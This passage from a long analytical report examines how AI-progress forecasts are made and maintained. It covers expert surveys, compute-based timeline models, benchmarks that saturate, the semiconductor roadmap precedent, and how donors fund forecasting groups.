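A question can also stop being useful when the technology overtakes it. In its fourth wave, in late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time FRI published the results, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

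A commenter on those results points out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five. Before GPT-5.2, four models had each solved one problem (7%), and together they had solved three different ones. The new model therefore raised the total by two, a smaller gain than the jump from 7% to 33% suggests. The panel was too pessimistic, but the small test makes its mistake look larger than it was.

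Something similar happened during the eighth wave. FRI asked what length of software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The three groups' medians were between 3 and 4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR had added an Anthropic model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Once AI has passed a test, asking about it again produces no new information. Organisers can substitute a harder test, but then they lose the comparison with earlier waves. The question about AI's overall impact has lasted longer because it doesn't depend on any particular test. It is also much harder to score, since reasonable people in 2040 may disagree about whether AI's impact has been more like that of electricity or agriculture. A panel probably needs both broad questions to track opinion over decades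 and precise ones to find out which panellists forecast well.

The panel has run more waves since then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth, on subjects such as catastrophes and cybercrime, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth. Monthly themes keep a panel interesting for its members and for journalists, but they leave less room for repeating old questions.

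### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites people who recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, so each round has a new sample. The surveys can show how opinion in the field has changed, but generally not how many individuals changed their minds.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues trace how the dates by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of surpassing people at every task and in every occupation changed from one survey round to the next.

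| Round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast for tasks hardly moved in six years, then came 13 years closer the following year. Over the same periods, the forecast for occupations moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier. A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Baobao Zhang and colleagues, 2022), suggests that the early stability in the task forecast was real. Its respondents gave a 50% chance of a similar milestone by 2060, and researchers contacted for the first time had much the same views as those in the 2016 survey. ChatGPT's release in late 2022, between the second and third AI Impacts rounds, is an obvious explanation for the sudden change.

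In the surveys that Sarma and colleagues list, the forecast dates moved later before they moved earlier. The 50% date was around the middle of the century in the first survey and 2061 in the second, so the record does not show the "consistent shift toward earlier estimates" that they describe. The surveys also had different respondents.

How AI Impacts phrased the question affected the answers as much as when it asked. It gave half of the respondents fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probability that AI would reach a milestone by each. It gave the other half fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take to reach each. In 2023, the fixed-year answers implied a 50% chance of AI surpassing people at every task within 34 years, while the fixed-probability answers implied the same chance within 17 years.

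That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift between rounds. It doesn't explain the shift, because AI Impacts used both versions each time. Even the later of the two 2023 forecasts implied a shorter wait than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. But a survey that switched versions between rounds could have reported a large change in expert opinion when there was none. Averaging the two versions keeps the series comparable, but it doesn't show which version, if either, reflects what researchers believe.

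In all three rounds, the forecasts for occupations were more than 60 years later than those for tasks, and this gap may have a similar cause. Before giving a date for the automation of all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first could easily have led them to give a later date.

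Forecasts for specific achievements moved much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023, including folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel. The 50% dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Compared with 2016, predictions for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. Researchers apparently changed their view of where AI was heading much more than their view of the next few steps. They may have had good reasons, but they may also hold their opinions about distant milestones less firmly.

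AI Impacts has tried to keep its survey rounds comparable. Its *FAQ* states that the questions have been almost identical every time, apart from additions and small edits for accuracy. The 2022 and 2023 surveys kept every task from 2016, including any that AI might already have mastered. The largest change came in 2023, when the project began inviting authors from six publication venues instead of two. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest.

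About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited in 2023 took part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to accept. Women still took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and people whose first degree was from Asia at 84% of it. Those with first degrees from Asia expected AI to surpass people sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given slightly earlier dates. Paying about 2,000 people $50 each cost roughly $100,000, about a ninth of what a year of LEAP could cost in basic payments.

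Changing how answers are combined can also make survey rounds hard to compare. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. Its reanalysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, finds that using medians instead would change the combined forecast a great deal, but using more flexible curves would hardly change it. Its author has very little confidence that medians would be an improvement. The code and data are open, so anyone who changes the method can apply the new method to earlier rounds too, and AI Impacts plans to use the code in future.

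TheSURVEY schedule has been less reliable than the questions. The second survey came six years after the first, and the journal article on the 2023 round appeared two years after that survey closed. In October 2025, AI Impacts still listed the results of its 2024 round as "coming soon". They have since appeared in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose title sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". FRI published the results of its eighth wave within about two months. A round every few years is enough to follow slow changes of opinion, but after a year like 2026, results from 2024 are mainly of historical interest.

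AI Impacts pays people for taking part, whatever they predict. Its questions also make the forecasts hard to score later, because a task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, even if none chooses to. If nobody ever builds a laundry-folding robot, there may be no way to tell whether the forecasters were wrong or laboratories could have built one but chose not to.

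### Two older series

Japan's government has run national Delphi surveys of science and technology since 1971, roughly every five years. In each one, a large number of experts estimate when several hundred developments will happen over the next few decades. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, a government research institute, has been responsible for the series since the early 1990s. The government also writes a new science and technology plan every five years and draws on the results, so the surveys, unlike LEAP, have a regular user with a deadline.

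The institute also checks its old forecasts by asking experts which predicted developments have happened. By its count, roughly two-thirds of the topics in the first survey came true at least in part within about twenty years. That is higher than the 45% for *The Year 2000*, but experts can be generous in deciding what came true "in part". The surveys also asked for dates rather than probabilities, so it is hard to say how confident the experts should have been. Many topics change from one survey to the next as technologies arrive or lose importance, so the series is better for learning how past forecasts turned out than for following opinion on a single question.

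The computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his wife, Mary Horvitz, endowed Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence in 2014, intending it to last at least a century. A standing committee appoints a new panel of experts every five years to report on the state of AI and its likely effects. The first two panels reported in 2016 and 2021.

Because of the endowment, the organisers don't have to win a new grant for each report, and the five-year rule sets when the next one is due. Neither requires anyone to check the previous report's predictions. The second panel answered a list of "standing questions" that later panels can take up again, but it answered them in essays, and the membership changes each time. Readers can compare the essays to see how expert concerns have shifted, but they can't calculate a Brier score without probabilities. The committee could fix this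 with little extra work by asking each panel to attach a few probabilities to its answers, which the next panel could then grade.

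## Models, roadmaps and measurements that others can maintain

A panel's forecast changes only when the organisers ask the panel again, whereas anyone can update a model's forecast by entering a better number and rerunning the model, as long as its author published the workings. The model's forecast can then be maintained after the author loses interest, but only if somebody keeps the inputs current and somebody else checks the arithmetic.

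### From the brain to a date

Sarma and colleagues call Cotra's *Biological Anchors* the most influential model of this kind. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and how much the best-funded project could afford in each future year. The forecast date is when such a project could first afford the required computation.

Cotra based her estimates of the required computation on biology. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that a computer might need about 10¹⁵ operations a second to match the brain, though plausible figures ranged over several orders of magnitude. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's learning up to that age takes roughly 10²⁴ operations. Cotra also estimated that all nervous systems over the course of evolution performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She spread her probability over these two "anchors" and several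 in between.

If a project needs *R* operations, can afford *A* today, and can afford *g* times as much each year, the wait in years is

*T* = log(*R*/*A*) / log *g*

Suppose a project needs a million times the computation it can afford now. If affordable computation doubles every year, the wait is 20 years, and if it quadruples, the wait is 10. Faster growth also makes a mistake about the brain matter less, since raising the requirement a thousandfold adds 10 years in the first case and 5 in the second.

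In Cotra's full model, chips get cheaper, budgets grow and algorithms need less computation, all at rates that can vary over time. In 2022, she used newer figures for algorithms and spending and moved her median forecast about ten years earlier, to around 2040.

Critics attacked the anchors. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this kind of forecast "the trick that never works", pointing out that Hans Moravec and others had been comparing computers with brains for decades. He argued that the brain's computation may have little to do with what an AI needs, and that one new algorithm could make the estimate obsolete. Another reviewer, Jennifer Lin, argued that the key inputs are so uncertain that people who start with different beliefs will mostly keep them. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, defended the model as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it.

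That defence is reasonable, but with bounds 17 orders of magnitude apart, the forecast depends mostly on the weights Cotra chose. The structure of her model was more durable, because a reader can reject the brain comparison and still use the rest.

### Adding AI's effect on research

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, built on Cotra's model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He kept the comparison between computation needed and computation available, and used her work to set the amount needed. He replaced her fixed trends with a feedback loop in which AI takes over some of the research that improves chips and algorithms, and those improvements bring more capable AI sooner.

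In a simplified version of Davidson's model, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*) if AI does a share *f* of the tasks at no cost and people move to the remaining tasks without friction. Automating 20% of the work makes research 1.25 times as fast, 50% makes it twice as fast, and 90% makes it ten times as fast. The full model includes bottlenecks that reduce these speedups. Even so, Davidson found that under a wide range of assumptions, the step from AI that helps researchers slightly to AI that replaces them could take a few years instead of decades.

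The loop added new unknowns that largely determine the result, above all how quickly AI can take over research tasks. But the model was easy to rerun because Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, helped turn it into an interactive website. A blogger writing as John C reran it in 2025 and got the updated date of around 2030 that Sarma and colleagues cite.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

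The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has changed its forecasts most often. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They later clarified that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were later. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the scenario's timeline, had expected superhuman coding to take about three times as long as the project's own forecasters expected.

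In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner published a new model. Like Davidson's, it tracks computation and accounts for AI speeding up research, but it starts from METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete rather than from the brain. The main milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding.

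The table shows the dates by which two of the forecasters gave this milestone a 50% chance.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model based on METR's task lengths |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Newer METR data, faster trend |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding speed and company revenue added |

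The first of these forecasts gave later dates than many readers of *AI 2027* had expected, and the press treated it as a retreat, with headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Within three months, the forecasters had moved their dates earlier by about a year and a half.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons in enough detail to separate data from judgement. METR had revised its test, new AI models had done well on it, and Kokotajlo now thought task lengths were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from those that take a person three years to those that take one. On a simple exponential trend, that reduction removes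 1.6 doublings, or about six of the eighteen months by which his date moved.

By August the forecasters had lost some confidence in task length as a guide. Nobody knew what length would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite length would. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. If *U* is the uplift today, *U*\* is the uplift at full automation, and *U* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

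*d* × log₂[(*U*\* − 1) / (*U* − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated 2 for today's uplift, 20 for full automation and 5 months for the doubling time. That gives 5 × log₂(19) = 21 months, or May 2028. Other estimates of today's uplift give very different dates, as the table shows.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (survey of Anthropic's staff) | September 2027 | June 2027 |
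| 2 (Kokotajlo) | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 1.2 (top of the range in a METR study) | May 2029 | August 2028 |
| 1.04 (bottom of that range) | April 2030 | April 2029 |

Anthropic's employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. METR thinks its figures are too low, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part in the study. The dates in the table span almost three years, mostly because people disagree about how much AI already speeds up coding. Better measurement could narrow that range before full automation arrives.

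Forecasts based on task length, uplift and revenue gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. But one person had guessed the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their views. The update that reported these forecasts also corrected a shortcut in the code that had made the dates too early. It came out late because the team had been finishing other publications, and some of the model's input data dated from the previous December.

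People who share a model can still disagree. One forecaster, writing for the AI Futures Project, suspected that, apart from the explicit inputs, he and Kokotajlo differed most in their intuitions about how far the trend in coding agents would go.

A larger correction came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2<sup>0.8</sup>). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

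They kept the model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, was February 2027. They also tried several simpler methods, including a small model of Davidson's, and most gave dates in 2027 or the first half of 2028. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

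METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by overall progress of between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate, which by the same calculation implies a speed-up from AI of between 1.2 and 2.4. Selecting the few simulated futures that match 1.7 also relies on the part of the model that the forecasters had considered least likely. Their explanations of what went wrong are still preliminary. But outsiders can see the failure because the August forecast was public and numerical.

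### Few teams and little checking

In weather forecasting and economics, competing groups have spent decades testing one another's models. Sarma and colleagues find that AGI modelling has few independent teams, and that each influential model is usually the work of a single team or person. Some critics have written careful reviews, but nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions.

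Several of these projects involve the same people. Matthew Barnett wrote the Metaculus question on general AI and co-wrote Epoch AI's *The Direct Approach* (2023). That model, a rival to *Biological Anchors*, estimates the computation needed from the performance of neural networks instead of from the brain. Its median was around 2033 in March 2026. Cotra and Kokotajlo both gave Sarma and colleagues comments on their report. This overlap is not improper, but when several models agree, it may be because the people who built them share assumptions.

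Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to rebuild the main models and find out which inputs affect the forecast date most. They also propose funding models with different structures, appointing "red teams" to look for conditions under which a forecast would fail, and publishing a comparison of each model's assumptions. Universities, governments and civil society groups would do the testing, independently of the AI companies that the forecasts are about.

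The comparison of assumptions would be the easiest to start and probably the most useful. The AI Futures Project changed its methods twice between April and November, so a year-long replication would test a model the project no longer used. A public archive of each version, with its inputs and predictions, would let outsiders check old versions at their own pace.

The report's production shows why checking matters. Sarma and colleagues disclose that they used language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) for most of the drafting, while people directed, checked and revised the text. The drafts included references to papers that didn't exist, and the researchers say each of them checked every reference. The final report still repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts. Human writers have repeated it too, so the error may not have come from the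 language models. Using three AI companies' products was also slightly awkward for a report that recommends independence from those companies.

### Yardsticks that expire

Forecasting models like these need a long, consistent record of what AI can do, but AI keeps improving until existing tests can no longer measure its progress. Researchers introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, in 2020. GPT-3 scored about 43%, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and other leading models then scored in the high 80s, so after about three years the test could barely distinguish the best models from one another.

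Some of the rise in MMLU scores may not have been real improvement. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 filled it in correctly 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions during training. A straight line through the scores would therefore have exaggerated progress at first and later made it look as if progress had stopped.

Harder tests have not lasted much longer. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was about 8% at the start of 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 74.2% with tools. Sarma and colleagues recommended FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, as a test that would take much longer to saturate. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an OpenAI model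 scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, up from a best of about 5% fourteen months earlier. Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared that tier saturated.

Switching to a harder test makes new results hard to compare with old ones, as changing the questions does in a repeated survey. If one model scores 88% on the old test and its successor scores 20% on the new one, readers can't tell from those scores how much better the successor is. Someone has to run several models on both tests and work out how the scales correspond. Epoch AI does this across many benchmarks and combines the results in its Capabilities Index. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the leading score on the index at 161 and the growth rate at 15 points a year.

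METR's measure has no fixed maximum score. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) now puts the doubling time at 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

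The difference in doubling times greatly affects forecasts. Starting from 27 hours, AI would reach a working month of 167 hours in about 18 months on the old trend and in 9 or 10 months on the new one.

METR has to keep rebuilding its tests. When it switched to version 1.1 in January 2026, the measured trend became faster, which was one reason the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier in April. Testing longer tasks also costs more. If three people each try 50 tasks of 27 hours, METR pays for 4,050 hours of skilled work, and the cost doubles every time the tasks double in length.

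The measured time horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a time horizon of years to decades on software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. METR's figure can therefore show how fast AI is improving on METR's tasks, but it is not a general measure of how long AI can work unaided.

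Forecasters depend on METR for the time-horizon series and on Epoch AI for a database of the computation used to train leading models. That computation has grown four- to fivefold a year. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and answers. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only when OpenAI announced a new model's score. Epoch AI's database may be sound, but forecasters would be safer if a second group could check it.

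### A roadmap that lasted a generation

The semiconductor industry maintained a shared long-range forecast for more than twenty years. The US Semiconductor Industry Association organised the first national roadmap in 1992 and published new editions in 1994 and 1997. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan then joined, and the document became the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*. It covered about the next 15 years. The associations published a full edition every two years and an update in most years between.

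Hundreds of engineers from chipmakers, equipment suppliers, universities and laboratories wrote the roadmap in working groups. Many were volunteers whose employers paid their salaries during the work. For each future year, they listed what a chip would require, such as the size of its smallest features. They marked each requirement to show whether manufacturers already had a solution, knew of one or had none. Equipment makers could see from the gaps, marked in red, what to work on and roughly when customers would need it.

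This gave companies a commercial reason to keep a 15-year forecast up to date. A supplier that began developing a machine for the wrong generation of chips could lose years of work. The forecast for year 15 was useful mainly because it would become the forecast for year 5 a few editions later.

The roadmap ended in its old form in 2016. About twenty companies were making the most advanced logic chips around 2001, but only four were by 2016, and those four had less to gain from planning together in public. Making transistors smaller had also become much more expensive, while phones and data centres needed improvements that the old measures of progress didn't capture. The US association turned to other ways of planning research.

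IEEE, a professional association of engineers, took over much of the work and launched the *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* in 2016, led by Paolo Gargini, who had chaired its predecessor. The new roadmap still covers about 15 years, but it now bases its chip requirements on what phones, data centres and other systems will need. The forecast survived because many of its contributors moved to IEEE when the original sponsors left.

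AI forecasters would struggle to copy the original arrangement. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI, just as only a few made the most advanced chips in 2016, and Sarma and colleagues point out that these companies hold the most informative data on how far AI has automated research. Outsiders can maintain a record of benchmark scores, but they need the companies' cooperation to learn how much of the research AI is doing.

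### Did Moore's law fulfil itself?

Moore's law is the best-known success in technology forecasting. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for decades.

The roadmaps used Moore's law as their baseline, so companies were working to make the forecast come true. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore himself calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep to it. On this view, the industry's success shows that it could meet a schedule, but doesn't show that Moore could predict the future.

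The objection is partly right, but it explains some results better than others. Chips stayed fairly close to Moore's first prediction between 1965 and 1975, when no industry roadmap existed. Later, competition sometimes made the roadmap wrong. The 1994 edition predicted chips with 130-nanometre features for 2004, but manufacturers competed to beat the schedule and began selling them in 2001.

Shared expectations also couldn't overcome physical limits. The 2001 edition projected that the fastest parts of a chip would run at nearly 29 gigahertz by 2016. Chipmakers wanted faster processors just as much as smaller transistors, but the heat became unmanageable, and ordinary processors in 2016 ran at around 4 gigahertz.

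Industry planning doesn't fully explain the steady progress of chips, although it may have made that progress faster or kept it going longer. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond's *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016) used historical data on 53 technologies, most of which had nothing like the semiconductor roadmap. Farmer and Lafond repeatedly forecast costs using only the data available up to a given year, then compared the forecasts with what happened. Many costs fell at fairly steady rates, and the size of the forecast errors at different horizons was also predictable. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* brings together a decade of this work at Oxford.

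Moore's law should count as a successful forecast of what would happen if companies kept spending heavily to keep pace with it. It is weaker evidence that an outsider could forecast a technology whose developers aren't trying to meet the predicted date.

AI forecasts can make the outcomes they predict more or less likely. An early date can attract money and researchers. Sam Altman of OpenAI has set an internal goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project hopes its forecast will instead slow development. Lifland and colleagues argue that their forecast for 2027 makes it urgent to pause or slow the most advanced development. If governments did so and the date passed without the predicted advances, nobody could tell whether the forecast had been wrong or the warning had worked.

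Models partly avoid this problem because graders can score their parts separately. They can check Cotra's assumptions about spending, chip prices and algorithms against what happened, even if AGI never arrives. If a government limits spending on AI, graders can put the actual spending into an archived version of a model and see whether it predicts the progress that followed.

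## Funding terms and dependence on a few donors

Panels, models and archives all need money for upkeep, and donors usually commit it for much shorter periods than the forecasts cover. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes a founding grant of $1,071,000 over two years for FRI's expert panel. That is about $536,000 a year, less than the panellists' basic payments alone could cost. FRI needs other donors or its general funds even to finish the planned three years.

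### What each kind of money rewards

Forecasters' choice of questions depends on how long their money lasts and on what the funder can see when deciding whether to pay again.

| Source of money | Usual length | What the funder sees at renewal | What that rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grant | A few months to 2 years | A finished report or tool, and scores on questions that have resolved | Small, well-defined projects and short questions |
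| Commissioned tournament or report | One contest or report | Entrants, rankings and answers to the client's questions | Questions the client faces now |
| Platform revenue | No fixed term | Sales or trading fees | Questions that bring customers back |
| General support | About 3 years | The whole group's papers, users and reputation | Keeping one donor's confidence |
| Endowment | No end date | No renewal | Whatever the founding rules require |

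If a group with a two-year project grant applies for renewal after 18 months, the funder can check only the forecasts that came due in that time, however good the group's forecasts for 2040 may be. Some projects are much shorter. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Red Line Evaluations* describes $125,000 for three months' work on defining and forecasting tests of whether an AI system has crossed a danger threshold. A group can write good questions in three months, but that is too little time to build a track record.

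Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited projects on AI and forecasting, typically offering $100,000 to $1 million for six months to two years. Coefficient Giving favored applicants with a realistic plan, relevant experience, and evidence that people making high-stakes decisions wanted the work. It also preferred forecasts that would change what someone does. Its examples of forecasts that usually wouldn't were a candidate's chances rising from 45% to 60% and a 0.1°C increase in the temperature predicted for ten years' time. These criteria are sensible, but demand for a forecast is hard to show before anyone faces the decision it would help with.

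Metaculus does a lot of commissioned work. It sells workshops, private copies of its platform, and predictions from its most accurate forecasters, whom it calls Pro Forecasters. Its public contests often have a partner with an immediate use for the results. In 2025 the investment firm Bridgewater Associates ran a $25,000 contest that drew more than 17,000 entrants, and Metaculus (2025) reports that Bridgewater's first contest had led to several job offers. A company looking for recruits needs a ranking within months, so it has little use for questions about 2040. Many of the other contests Metaculus announced that year covered a single quarter, season, or year.

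Clients sometimes pay for longer forecasts. Coefficient Giving's Abundance & Growth Fund commissioned a report on the budgets of two US research agencies for 2026 to 2028. Metaculus also worked with Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, on a report with forecasts of 30 measures of human progress, some of them 100 years ahead. But a commission like this pays for only one set of forecasts, so repeating the questions in five years requires new funding. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* describes how even enthusiastic organisations struggle to get forecasts good enough to act on.

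Revenue from customers would free forecasters from relying on donors, and some forecasters see it as a sign that the work is valuable. But trading fees give platforms an incentive to favour questions that resolve quickly, and the market for research tools is small. Ozzie Gooen founded QURI, the small group that makes the estimation tools Guesstimate and Squiggle. In the comments on *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, he explains that finding a large market would probably have meant changing direction, and that selling to companies would have drawn QURI away from the researchers it wanted to help. A public forecast for 2040 is even harder to sell, because anyone can read it for free.

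General support gives staff the most freedom to do maintenance and follow-up that no client would commission. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* lists $6.3 million over three years, and its *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists $10.08 million over another three years, awarded in February 2025. Metaculus had to seek funding more often, receiving $5.5 million in 2022, $3 million in April 2023 and $2.75 million in April 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*.

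An endowment, like the one behind Stanford's hundred-year study, avoids renewals but is expensive. If a fund can safely spend 4% of its value each year, replacing FRI's latest general support of $3.36 million a year would require an $84 million endowment. Paying survey respondents a total of $100,000 every two years would require only $1.25 million.

Few donors in this field are likely to fund endowments. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) says that the founders of Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, intend to spend down their money. Donors who expect AGI around 2030 also have little reason to set money aside for forecasting in 2060.

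### Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund

Open Philanthropy's AI governance team handled the foundation's forecasting grants until forecasting became a separate programme, which Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program* in February 2024. The programme had two full-time staff and aimed mainly to improve high-stakes decisions. Tereick said the forecasting team didn't yet know which kind of project was most promising and would probably try several.

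The programme became the Forecasting Fund after Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Coefficient Giving lists four kinds of work that it supported:

- platforms and practical tools, including AI forecasters
- research on methods, especially for questions whose answers are hard to measure
- tournaments on subjects that Coefficient Giving's other programmes cover
- projects to get decision-makers to use forecasts, particularly on global catastrophic risks

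The fund reportedly granted $15.9 million in 2025. If all of FRI's $10.08 million counts towards that year, FRI received about 63% of the money.

In its December 2025 newsletter, Coefficient Giving was still inviting proposals, with $8–10 million to give away. Applications closed on 6 February 2026, and nineteen days later Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund and expected to support fewer proposals than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March. The programme had lasted just over two years, which was shorter than the three-year term of its 2025 grants to FRI.

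Neither notice gives a reason. A shortage of money seems unlikely, since Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed more than $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than the year before. The Forecasting Fund's share was less than 1.6%. The call for proposals predicted that AI would soon match or beat the best superforecasters at a much lower cost, which would weaken the case for supporting human forecasters. But Coefficient Giving hasn't said this was why it closed the fund.

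Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from a research centre at the University of Washington, shows that in March the funder also still listed forecasting in another call, for courses, fellowships and events. Its AI programme had funded some forecasting all along, including FRI's expert panel and $532,400 of tournaments at Metaculus.

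For AI forecasters, the main change may be that they now compete with other AI projects for funding. The closure is probably worse for people working on long-range questions about other technologies. A fund for AI has little reason to pay for better forecasts of fusion power, and only slightly more to pay for forecasts of brain emulation.

### What happened to the grantees

Metaculus shows no public sign of shrinking. In May 2026, six weeks after the fund closed, Metaculus's chief executive discussed the site's forecasts of US employment in 2035 on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Turan, 2026). Since late 2025 the site has added about a million predictions and resolved about 2,700 more questions. These figures don't measure its finances, and AI forecasters may have made many of the new predictions.

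Metaculus' questions also depend a little less on the company than they used to. Metaculus rewrote its software in 2024 and made the code public, and a dozen organisations had copied it by early 2025. If Metaculus closed, someone else could run the platform, but would also need the stored forecasts and people willing to resolve the questions.

The full effect on FRI may not show for some time. If its general support began when Open Philanthropy awarded it, the money will last until early 2028, a few months before the expert panel is due to end. FRI will then need to renew both, without a dedicated forecasting fund to apply to.

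QURI stopped new research and development in June 2026 and has no full-time employees. Gooen had taken an AI safety job at Google DeepMind, and also cited concerns about tight computing budgets and the prospect of AGI arriving soon. The closure of the Forecasting Fund may have contributed, but Gooen doesn't blame it for the decision. QURI has enough money to keep its main tools running for at least four years, because servers and software updates are cheap. It is formally ending two other projects, Foretold and Metaforecast, which had already stopped working.

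Gooen writes that two funders took an interest in this kind of work, first the FTX Future Fund and then the Forecasting Fund, but both closed fairly quickly. A third supporter of QURI, the Long-Term Future Fund, is also closing. According to *Closing the LTFF*, its managers wanted to do other work and found many of their favourite grants legally complicated. Neither reason concerned the quality of anyone's forecasts. The fund's successor focuses on AI.

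Having several funders protects a group only if the funders are unlikely to leave together. Suppose each of three donors has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.8%. If the same change of strategy would lead all three to leave, it is 20%. Funders in this field are less independent than a list of their names suggests. For example, most of the Long-Term Future Fund's remaining money will go through a new joint funding round called Lightcone Commons, whose other donors include Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Good Ventures.

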